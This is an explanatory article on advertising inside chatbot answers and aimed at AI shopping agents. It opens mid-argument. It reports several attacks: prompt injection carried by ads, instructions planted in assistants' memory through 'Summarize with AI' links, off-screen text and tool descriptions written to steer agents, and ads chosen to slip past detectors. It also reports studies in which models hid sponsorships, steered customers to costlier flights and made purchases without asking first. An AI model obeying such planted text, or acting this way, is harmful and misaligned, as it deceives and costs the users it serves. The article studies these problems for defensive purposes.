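The rules also work only in a browser. Ghostery, another maker of blockers, says in *How to Block Ads on ChatGPT* that extensions can't change what appears in ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps. OpenAI could therefore avoid many blockers by persuading people to use the apps. It could also keep rearranging its page markup, as Facebook did. But it offers an ad-free plan with lower limits, which gives people who dislike ads an alternative to blocking them and may make a long fight less worthwhile for both sides.

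### Putting an ad into a sentence

The simplest way to blend an ad into a chatbot's answer is to rewrite the finished answer. A program gives a language model the user's question, the answer, the name of a product and a few of its selling points, and tells the model to work the product in. Someone who asks about last-minute travel might get the original advice plus a sentence about an airline's cheap flights.

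A company can also supply the ad before the model writes. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two proposals of this kind. Hajiaghayi and colleagues would hold an auction for each section of an answer, based on the bid, the ad's relevance and the chance of a click. The model would then use the winning ad, along with its other source material, to write that section. Dubey and colleagues would let advertisers bid for prominence, so that a higher bid buys more words or a better position.

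Other proposals let bids influence the choice of each word. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a scheme by Dütting and colleagues, each advertiser's own model produces probabilities for the next token, and the auction combines them according to the bids.

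Suppose an answer has reached "A good shoe for beginners is the", and two invented brands, Alder and Birch, are bidding. Alder bids three times as much as Birch. If the auction takes an average weighted by the bids, the result is:

| Next word | Alder's proposal | Birch's proposal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 10% | 62.5% |
| Birch | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Another brand | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |

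Nobody in this example is bidding for the reader. Soumalias and colleagues address that by starting from a model that tries to satisfy the user and limiting how far advertisers can pull it away. A standard way to write such a compromise is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(value to advertisers / τ)

where τ is a number that the chatbot's owner sets. If the original model would recommend a certain hotel in 10% of its answers, and such an answer has a value of 2 to advertisers, the hotel appears in 45% of answers when τ is 1 but only 15% when τ is 4. A reader who sees the hotel recommended can't tell whether that answer would have appeared anyway.

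Heineking and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet deployed ads in the text of language models' answers. ChatGPT began showing ads the next month, but in a separate box below the answer. Copilot's ads also appear below the answer. Adblock Plus says that shopping assistants are already moving towards ads within the answer, but gives no examples. *AdSteer*, a November 2026 paper on native ads in model output, uses a language model to judge whether users would notice the linked products in an answer and want to click on them.

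In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box, since people come to ChatGPT for the personalised conversation. The worry is reasonable, but OpenAI has repeatedly promised to keep ads out of answers, and breaking that promise could drive users to other chatbots.

### Detectors and a change of style

There is no public collection of real blended ads, so researchers build their own datasets. The first large one, Webis Generated Native Ads 2024, had 11,303 answers from Microsoft Copilot and the search assistant YouChat, and GPT-4 inserted ads into more than half of them. Heineking and colleagues used its 2025 successor, which contains 44,727 answers. The 30,731 originals come from four AI search services and mostly reply to questions with commercial value, such as how to find last-minute travel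 deals. The other 13,996 are copies in which a language model inserted an ad for a real product or service.

Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on this collection and then changed the ads. Drawing on marketing research, they wrote prompts for four styles of ad, which could be overt or covert and could appeal to reason or to emotion. An overt, emotional ad might promise the holiday of a lifetime, while a covert, rational one might list an airline among several options and mention its low fares. For the covert, rational style, they told the model to hide that it was promoting anything and to avoid openings such as "consider" and "for those", which often reveal inserted ads.

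They gave these prompts to the older models that wrote the original ads and to newer ones, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4. They also gave the newer models the original prompts. This produced nine new test sets, each with the same 1,904 answers, products and selling points, so that only the writing differed.

Two of the detectors use BERT and ModernBERT to mark which tokens belong to an ad. These neural networks process each token in the context of the whole answer. Three others take pairs of sentences and estimate whether the second would have followed the first in an ordinary answer. The last two are simpler programs that classify each sentence separately. One is a random forest, like AdGraph's classifier, and the other is a support-vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between ad sentences and ordinary ones. The table shows each detector's recall.

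| Detector | Original test ads | Overt, emotional ads by newer models | Covert, rational ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT, tokens | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
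| SVM | 81.2% | 72.4% | 50.8% |

The random forest relied on particular words and lost more than half its recall when those words changed. Changing the style of the ads reduced its recall more than changing the model that wrote them. Its recall was 72.1% on ads that newer models wrote from the original prompts, but only 46.1% on covert, rational ads by the older models. Emotional ads were usually easier to detect than rational ones. Heineking and colleagues suggest that an emotional story needs extra vocabulary, which gives a detector more evidence.

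Even in its worst test, ModernBERT missed only 22 of the 1,904 ads, compared with 3 in the original test. Its precision of 99.5% implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads, whereas the SVM flagged about 40% of them. But two-thirds of the test answers had no ad, and in real use that share could be far higher. If one answer in 1,000 contained an ad, ModernBERT would raise more than two false alarms for every ad it found.

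A blocker also has to locate the ad exactly, or it may delete useful advice. ModernBERT had an F1 of 0.80 for marking the exact boundaries of the product, the advertiser and the rest of the promotion in the original ads. Its F1 fell to 0.69 on covert, rational ads by newer models. Heineking and colleagues also worry that phones might not be able to run the better detectors, although ModernBERT is tiny by current standards.

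How the researchers made the data may have helped the detectors, because one system wrote each answer and a different model then inserted an ad. A detector might learn to spot the join between the two texts rather than the advertising. The sentence-pair detectors do nearly this, since they look for a sentence that doesn't belong after the previous one. If advertisers' bids had influenced every word, there would be no join. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only ads added to finished answers, and they plan to study ads that influence the whole answer.

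The experiment also tests a change of style rather than an attack on a particular detector. The models wrote one version of each ad without feedback from a detector, and every ad was tested, without selecting for those likely to pass. A real advertiser with a copy of the detector could write ten versions and publish the one most likely to pass. If the detector's misses were independent, that version would almost certainly get past MPNet and have about a 10% chance of getting past ModernBERT.

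### Choosing the version that gets through

A team from Carnegie Mellon University had already tried this in Touché, a 2025 competition in which some entries generated ads and others detected them. The team first built a strong detector and then used it to make ads harder to detect (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025, *TeamCMU at Touché*).

The team trained its first detector on the 2024 Webis collection. A detector of this type was about 98% accurate on similar answers, but the first version caught only 35% of the ads that the team's own model wrote. So the team created harder training examples. Some were indirect ads for real products listed on Wikipedia. Others were neutral descriptions of the same products, meant to teach the detector that naming a product doesn't by itself make a text an ad. The team also took each example's difficulty into account during training. The best version caught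 92% of the ads.

The team then used this detector in two ways. In one, a model wrote ten versions of each ad, and the program kept the one that the detector scored as least likely to be an ad. In the other, the model wrote five versions of many ads, and the team trained it on the lowest-scoring version of each so that it learned to write low-scoring ads at the first attempt. The table shows how often the detector recognised the resulting ads. Temperature controls how much the model's wording varies.

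| How the model wrote the ads | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One version, no help from the detector | 91.85% | 89.02% |
| After training on low-scoring versions | 61.94% | 46.24% |
| Best of ten versions | 49.78% | 47.68% |

Luck explains most of the best-of-ten result. At the higher temperature, each version had about an 8% chance of escaping detection. If the ten outcomes had been independent, the detector would have caught all ten versions 43% of the time (0.9185¹⁰). It actually did so 50% of the time. The advertiser only needed to write ten versions and have the detector score them, without understanding the detector or calculating a gradient.

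The chosen ads were also harder for the team's other detectors to catch. The catch rate of one detector that the program had not consulted fell from 87% to 54%. But these detectors shared much of their training data. The competition's organisers used a hidden detector that the team couldn't query, and it caught 85.8% of the best-of-ten ads, compared with 99.6% of the ads from the organisers' basic generator. The team's ads were still harder to detect than the basic ones, but they lost most of the advantage they had against the team's own detectors. The hardest ads to detect came from another team, whose entry is described in *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025). The hidden detector caught 72.1% of them.

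Kim and colleagues also entered their detector, which came third of 16 by F1 but found only 47.9% of the ads in the competition's test. The winner found 75.8%. ModernBERT's 99.8% is much higher, but Heineking and colleagues trained their detectors on the newer, more varied collection and also took their original test ads from it. A detector for real ads would probably start out closer to the competition teams' position, because its makers wouldn't have examples from the companies writing the ads.

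Kim and colleagues call their method "adversarial co-evolution", which slightly overstates what they did. They improved the detector and then the ads, but they didn't retrain the detector on the ads that had fooled it. Retraining might restore much of its recall, as it did for spam filters, until the advertiser ran the selection again. The researchers also didn't measure whether the chosen ads would sell anything, and the version that looks least like an ad may be the weakest sales pitch.

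### When paid and unpaid text are the same

Even a better detector can't always tell paid recommendations from unpaid ones if it sees only the text. A chatbot might recommend an airline because the airline paid for the recommendation or because several travel guides praise it. The sentence could be the same in both cases, and the detector would then have to classify both the same way.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same sentence about an airline's cheap fares, and 300 of them see it because an advertiser paid. A filter that removes the sentence deletes 700 honest recommendations, and one that keeps it lets through all 300 ads. If a share p of the identical texts are ads, the filter's error rate on them is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. More training data can improve its estimate of p but can't help it tell which copies are ads.

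The high scores in these experiments don't contradict this. In the Webis collections, an answer counts as ad-free if the researchers did not insert an ad. The original answers may recommend products too, and nobody could check whether money had influenced them. The detectors learned to recognise inserted text, which is useful if advertisers insert text, but they could not learn which recommendations were paid for.

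Asking the chatbot doesn't settle the matter either. AdGuard's *ChatGPT might be getting ads soon*, written before ChatGPT had ads, describes a paying user who got an answer promoting a business platform with a limited-time discount. When the user asked whether this was an ad, ChatGPT replied that it had to include sponsor links. Other users thought it had made this up. AdGuard was less sure, but language models often invent explanations for their output, so the reply is weak evidence that anyone had paid.

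Some people may not care whether a chatbot's product mentions are paid for. AdGuard hides product cards on the AI search engine Perplexity even though Perplexity says they aren't sponsored, and it categorizes the rule under annoyances. It is also exploring using a language model to remove promotional passages from chatbot answers. A filter that removed all enthusiastic product mentions wouldn't need to determine which were paid for, but it would also remove the recommendations someone wanted when they asked which laptop to buy.

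Anyone who wants to know whether an advertiser paid to influence an answer needs evidence from outside the text. A researcher could ask the same questions many times through accounts with and without ads and compare how often each brand appears. If a brand appeared in 5% of 1,000 answers from one kind of account and 8% of 1,000 from the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the two kinds of account might use different models, and the test couldn't identify which answers had changed because of payment. It would also fail if the chatbot's owner gave everyone the same biased answers. Records of payments and of the model's instructions would be much better evidence, but the owner holds them.

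Ines Zelch, who worked on the 2026 style study, told Adblock Plus that a chatbot could influence a person over weeks or months without naming any product. This would be even harder to detect, because no single answer would contain an ad.

### Whether people notice

If software can't always identify a paid recommendation, readers must rely on their own judgment or a label. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested both with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each person used either a search page or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

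| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column averages each person's score, which is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people noticed none. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, only 22% reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

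Moving sponsored books to the front of the chatbot's list made little difference. Persuasion did change people's choices, and the five language models in the experiment were about equally good at it. This is somewhat reassuring about ads in a separate box, which the model writing the answer doesn't promote, but worrying about ads in the answer itself.

The chatbot that tried to hide its persuasion sold a third fewer sponsored books than the one that promoted them freely. Advertisers who wrote covert ads to get past a detector might lose a similar share of sales, but even then their rate would be almost twice the search page's.

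The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than 6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. But people in that group may have seen the labels without describing the chatbot as biased, because it had told them what it was doing. The 35.1% could therefore understate how many noticed the promotion. The books were also free, so people had little to lose from a bad choice. In a second test, they could swap their book for $1, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups.

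A smaller experiment also found that people have trouble noticing such ads. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads in its answers. Participants rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. In a 2025 survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% (two people) considered them acceptable.

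OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. These are the company's own measurements, and people may leave an ad alone because they haven't noticed it. The ads were also in labelled boxes below the answer, which people in these studies might have accepted more readily than ads in the answer itself.

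## Promotion aimed at AI agents that choose for the user

The chatbot in the e-book experiment had to persuade a person, who made the final choice. An AI agent can search for a book, compare sellers and place the order without its user seeing the pages it read. The agent then acts as the user's filter, so sellers have a reason to aim their promotion at it.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes assistance, in which the AI narrows the options and the person chooses, from delegation, in which the AI chooses and the person only approves the purchase. Delegation could happen on a large scale. Amazon's Shop Direct service includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and its Buy for Me agent can buy tens of millions of them.

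### What an agent leaves out

A shopping assistant leaves out almost everything, whereas an ad blocker removes only the ads. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models this in two steps. The assistant first ranks the products at random, giving products with higher weights better odds of a high rank, and shows the customer only the top few. The customer then chooses among those.

Suppose an assistant shows two of three kettles, which have weights of 5, 3 and 2. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to weight, then picks another from the remaining two in the same way. The kettle with weight 2 appears in 49% of its answers. If the maker rewrites that kettle's description and this doubles its weight to 4, it appears in 68%, even though neither the kettle nor customers' tastes have changed. If the other two makers then double their kettles' weights as well, all three kettles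 return to their original chances of appearing, but each maker now has to keep paying someone to write for the assistant.

### From clear product data to hidden instructions

Some changes meant to attract AI agents also help human shoppers, such as making a product's title more accurate or adding a missing measurement. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a system that looks for shopping questions where AI answers name a retailer's competitors but not the retailer. It compares the products' titles, structured data, reviews, prices and images, and calculates which of these correlate most strongly with appearing in answers. It then recommends changes, giving priority to features that correlate strongly and show a large gap between the retailer and its competitors. A correlation doesn't show that a change will work. Products with many reviews, for example, may appear often because they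 are well known.

Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" for writing meant to get a page into AI answers. The term dates from 2023 and is modelled on "search engine optimisation", the older practice of adapting pages to Google's ranking. A page might answer likely questions directly or put its main facts where a model can easily quote them. The same skills can be used to deceive. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which specially written web pages and plug-in documentation made AI search engines promote an attacker's products.

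Agents also choose which tools to use (outside programs that can search a shop or look up a flight), partly by reading each tool's description. Pouryousef and colleagues cite other research in which manipulative words in tool names and descriptions made agents prefer an attacker's server, which could then earn the attacker fees or advertising income. Few people read tool descriptions, so exaggerating in one is much less risky than exaggerating on an ordinary web page, where it may put readers off.

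Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, are at the deceptive end of the range, and ads can carry them. AdInject, a research attack from 2025, aims to place malicious content in front of web agents through ordinary ad delivery. An attacker who can buy ad space doesn't have to break into the website. The spyware company in The Citizen Lab's investigation exploited the advertising system in a similar way to reach people's devices.

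### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Real companies have tried something similar with links on their own websites. Microsoft (2026) reported that clicking some "Summarize with AI" buttons opens the user's assistant with a prompt written by the company. The prompt contains a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves the instruction, it could affect answers long after the user closes the page.

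Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools that make the technique easy to use. The affected answers could include advice on health, money or security, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026). These figures count attempts, not how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

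Another experiment, in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), suggests how much a saved preference could affect an agent's citations. When researchers wrote a preference for a particular publisher into the agent's memory, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. With GPT-6 Astra, the share for a right-leaning publisher rose from 24% to 78%. Claude models already cited most of the available sources, so the preference mainly moved the publisher higher up the list.

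The researchers put the preference in the memory themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a company could plant one. But it shows why planted memories are hard to defend against. Assistants are supposed to follow their users' preferences, so they can't ignore what they have saved. An assistant would have to keep track of whether the user wrote an instruction or clicked a link that contained it.

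### Turning a banner into something an agent can click

Advertisers first have to get agents to notice ads. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of the website of the Tiroler Tageszeitung, an Austrian newspaper, and filled it with banners, videos, cookie notices and subscription offers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser mainly by reading the page's code. The ten tasks included buying a subscription, finding discount codes and summarising the sports news, and each model attempted every task ten times, for 300 trials in total. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

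In the subscription tasks, the agents used a strip at the bottom of the page or a link at the top and ignored the banners at the sides. The researchers then removed the strip and tried different versions of the side banners. The table shows the number of runs, out of ten, in which each model clicked a banner.

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
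| Linked image with "Order Now" drawn on it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image with a real button over it | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Image with descriptive accessibility attributes | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Image with descriptive text placed off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Operator didn't click any of the first three versions. The agents that read page code clicked banners once the code described them as clickable, even when a person saw no difference. A publisher that wants an agent's attention adds text that only software reads, whereas Facebook disguised its code to keep software from finding ads.

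The experiment is more a test of whether agents notice an ad than of whether the ad persuades them, because the users had asked for a subscription and the link at the top of the page led to the same place as the banners. But off-screen text could make a claim that the visible banner does not, and a user who checked the page afterwards wouldn't see that claim.

The agents also stopped looking very early. None found an offer placed one screen below the top of the page unless the researchers asked them to look for discount codes. When asked, Claude found it in 8 of 10 runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. No agent reached a coupon placed ten pages down an endless feed. Nitu and colleagues therefore advise advertisers to place important offers near the top left, and to avoid video unless the page also gives the offer as text.

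One ad offered 20% off digital subscriptions and a chance to win a trip. When the researchers asked the agents to find a prize draw and enter it, GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in all ten runs and Gemini did so in seven. The prompt included made-up card details, which an agent might reasonably take as permission to pay, but a careful human assistant would probably have asked first. Operator, which pauses for confirmation before a purchase, refused such tasks.

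The agents resisted some attempts to influence them. They didn't buy a subscription just to read a paywalled article, and none accepted a cookie notice that used false urgency and claimed that 97.3% of users had agreed. These are old models, and stronger ones may search further and notice more. The experiment therefore supports the claim that page code affects what an agent perceives more strongly than it supports any estimate of how often today's agents would click.

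### Labels, positions and sales talk

Once an agent has found several products, sellers can try to influence its choice. In a study described by Columbia Business School, researchers built a mock shop that displayed eight products in a grid. They ran thousands of shopping sessions and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. AI agents chose products with a "Sponsored" badge less often and those with an "Overall Pick" badge more often when everything else was the same.

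All the models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. According to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 leaned towards the left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right. A seller that knows which agent is visiting could use this, much as a spammer benefits from knowing which words a filter treats as signs of legitimate mail.

*CAVEAT* (2026) seems to have found the opposite about sponsorship. In its simulated shop, the platform's preferred products occupied labelled sponsored slots near the top of the search results. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with little reasoning, bought the best product every time without these slots but only 63.3% of the time with them. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, purchases of that product rose from 0 to 48 out of 60.

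The results are probably compatible. The Columbia experiment separated the badge from the position, while a sponsored slot in *CAVEAT* combined a label with a prominent place. An agent can distrust the label and still buy the product because it comes first. If that happens, labelling ads won't protect users much as long as advertisers can also pay for the best position.

More reasoning may help AI agents resist the influence of a listing's position. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents looked at more listings than people do and were most likely to skip those in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly when they used little reasoning effort. With more effort, a product's displayed attributes could matter more than its position, but that also gives sellers a stronger reason to manipulate those attributes.

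Promotional wording also changes agents' choices, according to studies that Pouryousef and colleagues cite. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) treats this influence as a hidden price. If a claim that experts recommend a product were worth 10% to an agent, a $100 product with that claim could sell for $110 and remain just as attractive. The seller might need to add only a sentence, while improving the product would cost money.

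Agents can also prefer a familiar source without any sales talk. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 agent models and found that they favoured some sources even when other items met the same requirements, and sometimes chose a less suitable item. Supplying missing information or asking the agents to reconsider their assumptions about the source weakened the preference. Complete product data can therefore help small sellers compete with famous ones, as well as serve as promotion.

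### Ads in the tools that agents use

Agents increasingly get information from tools instead of web pages. Many connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server describes its tools, the agent calls one, and the reply goes into the text the model reads. The server's owner can put an ad in that reply. The user will see the ad, and any label on it, only if the model mentions them.

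In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues tried to measure how common these ads are. They identified 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 answered without a password and listed their tools. They then sent test queries to tools that seemed safe to call and used language models to check possible ads. They found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 servers (0.57%), and 226 of those returned ads when queried. Of 122,656 software packages that people can run on their own computers, only 52 served ads.

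The industry is better prepared than these figures suggest. The researchers confirmed 173 ad networks that target chatbots and agents, though only 10 servers' descriptions mentioned one. The owners of about half of the 226 servers had inserted the ads. Most of these ads were affiliate links, which pay the owner a commission if someone buys. An affiliate link doesn't prove that the commission changed the results, because the server might have recommended the product anyway.

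The count is a minimum because another 159,724 addresses required credentials, and the researchers didn't call tools that might change data or trigger a charge. They also didn't measure how many people used each server. One popular shopping server with ads could matter more than hundreds of abandoned ones.

The labels were poor. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of disclosure based on US and European rules:

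| Information given to the agent | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Why the server selected the ad | 5.5% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| A separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Almost two-thirds of the links also hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server owner's own site. EasyList's rules matched only 4.5% of the ad links. A filter list can't easily block the rest by domain, because the same domain may also provide the tool's ordinary content or belong to the shop.

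Many servers matched their ads to the user's request. The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ads that two replies share divided by the number of distinct ads across both. Repeating a query gave a similarity of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing the user's goal, for example from learning about a product to buying it, lowered it by 0.40. Each tool's disclosures stayed the same whatever the query.

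Pouryousef and colleagues measured what the servers sent, not how agents responded. If agents avoid items marked "Sponsored", as they did in the mock shop, a server that labels its ads will lose sales to one that doesn't. They propose adding a standard label to each ad in MCP, giving the advertiser, the reason for showing the ad and the link's destination. The program the user sees could then show the label regardless of what the model writes. This would help when server owners are willing to label their ads, but dishonest owners could leave the fields empty. A directory could still check for affiliate codes and hidden redirects.

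An agent's requests to tools can also reveal information about the user, because the agent fills them in from the conversation. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer how much a person would pay from how the agent describes that person, even if the agent never states a budget. A seller could then raise the price instead of advertising. Blocking ads wouldn't prevent this, but having the agent reveal less about the user might.

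### When the agent's owner wants a sale

Like sellers, the company that runs an agent can have reasons to favour a product, but it doesn't need to trick the model because it writes the agent's instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The company earned a commission on some airlines, and the instructions encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one. The study ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random to cancel out any bias towards particular airlines.

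Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model brought up a sponsored flight anyway at least sometimes. The last column of the table covers only those cases, averaged over the types of customer and reasoning levels tested.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
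|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of these models at recommending the cheaper flight and the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Choosing well for the user and disclosing payment are evidently separate abilities, so testing one gives little information about the other. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but some models described the sponsored one more favourably or left out its price. They used GPT-4o to judge these answers, which may have introduced some errors.

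The assistants also treated customers differently. They recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To study this more closely, Wu and colleagues told the models the customer's wealth w and the commission rate r, and described their choices with this formula:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (c − s) / w + γ × r × s)

Here c is the price of the cheaper flight, s is the price of the sponsored one, and σ converts the total into a probability. α reflects the model's general tendency to recommend sponsored flights, β the weight it gives to the customer's interests, and γ the weight it gives to the company's. If the flights cost $500 and $900, the extra $400 is 10% of the wealth of someone with $4,000 but only 0.2% for someone with $200,000. A model with a high β would therefore be less likely to recommend the sponsored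 flight to the first customer. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the size of the commission.

When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71% of cases.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that Wu and colleagues told the models to favour sponsors, so their experiment mainly shows that models follow instructions. The objection is fair about what companies do today, since nobody has shown that these assistants steer customers this way in public use. But following instructions can't explain why the models differed greatly when given the same ones. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored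 flight less often, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma studied the same conflict by changing whom a shopping agent worked for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Pouryousef and colleagues report that agents became less reluctant to choose items marked "Sponsored" when the instructions named a booking platform as the party they served. An agent's owner can therefore partly control its resistance to advertising, so a test of the underlying model can't guarantee that a company's shopping assistant will behave the same way.

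An AI agent's owner can benefit from its choices without selling ads or writing any such instruction. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested coding agents that had to pick a company's software kit for connecting a program to an AI model. Claude chose the kit of its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. The companies may not have intended this, since a model could have seen more examples of its maker's software during training, but a competing company loses the same business either way.

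### Will agents free users or capture them?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) expect agents to weaken the large platforms. A platform can keep users by making it hard to move their data or connect to a rival. It can refuse to offer other companies a technical connection, but it can't easily shut out an agent that reads the page and clicks the buttons as a person would. Users could then compare shops or combine services without relying on any one platform's interface, and the platform's ads would reach fewer people.

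The technical part of this argument has good evidence. Agents' success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. But the test doesn't measure whose interests an agent serves, and an agent that can use any shop can also take a commission from any of them. Marro and Torr acknowledge that commercial deals and the power of large agent companies could replace dependence on platforms with dependence on agents.

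Websites can also resist. Many forbid automated access in their terms, and Cloudflare, which protects websites, sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense. These defences also need classifiers, but here the website is trying to detect the user's software. One example in *Delegation Rights* (2026) is a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Shopping agents can save people time and find them better products, but the platform may face operational and commercial risks. The paper concludes that one rule for all platforms is unlikely to work well, because the benefits and risks vary.

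Gamba and colleagues are more worried about who writes the rules. They compare agents with ad blockers, spam filters, recommendation systems and automated financial advisers. In their account, spam filtering got much better for ordinary users but moved from public blocklists to the private systems of a few email providers, so people who thought a filter was unfair had less chance to challenge it. A product can therefore serve its users well while they lose any say in how it works.

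They see early signs of the same thing in MCP. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose technical changes, but a board of companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the budget and membership rules. Organisations representing users have no formal role in this governance. Most agents also run on a provider's servers, and the provider decides which tools they may call.

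This evidence shows who has power, but it doesn't show that users have been harmed so far. The protocol is open, and people can run their own agents and servers. The low share of servers with ads also suggests that advertisers haven't taken control of the public part of the system. But the flight experiment shows that an owner can make many models act against the customer's interests with a few sentences of instruction, which outsiders usually can't read.

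Gamba and colleagues want outside parties to be able to inspect agents' tool calls, and users to have a formal way to challenge the protocol's rules. They also propose a legal duty to users, like the one financial advisers have to their clients. Marro and Torr have more confidence in open-source agents and in records of which services an agent considered and why it chose one. The proposals complement each other, since a duty to serve the user is hard to enforce without such records.

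Running an open-source agent removes one conflict of interest, because users control the agent's instructions themselves, but sellers can still influence what the agent reads. For example, agents running on Browser Use, which is open source, bought newspaper subscriptions to enter a prize draw.

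## What the contest shows about making classifiers robust

A shop might hide instructions for AI agents in a product page, and an ad network might alter a banner's pixels. Both want software to make a wrong decision, but the shop can write almost anything, while the ad network can make only changes that readers won't notice. Much of the research on robust image classifiers assumes an attacker as restricted as the ad network, and researchers disagree about how often such attackers exist.

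### Are tiny changes a realistic threat?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that real attackers rarely face the limits of the standard test, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no convincing example.

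They sorted attackers by what they have to preserve. Their five categories fit advertising quite well:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example from advertising |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | An ad network altering a client's finished banner |
| The original's content | An advertiser recolouring a banner that must still show the same offer |
| A normal appearance | A scammer's harmless page for ad reviewers |
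| A payload | Spam that has to contain a link to the shop |
| Nothing | Text that only an AI agent will read |

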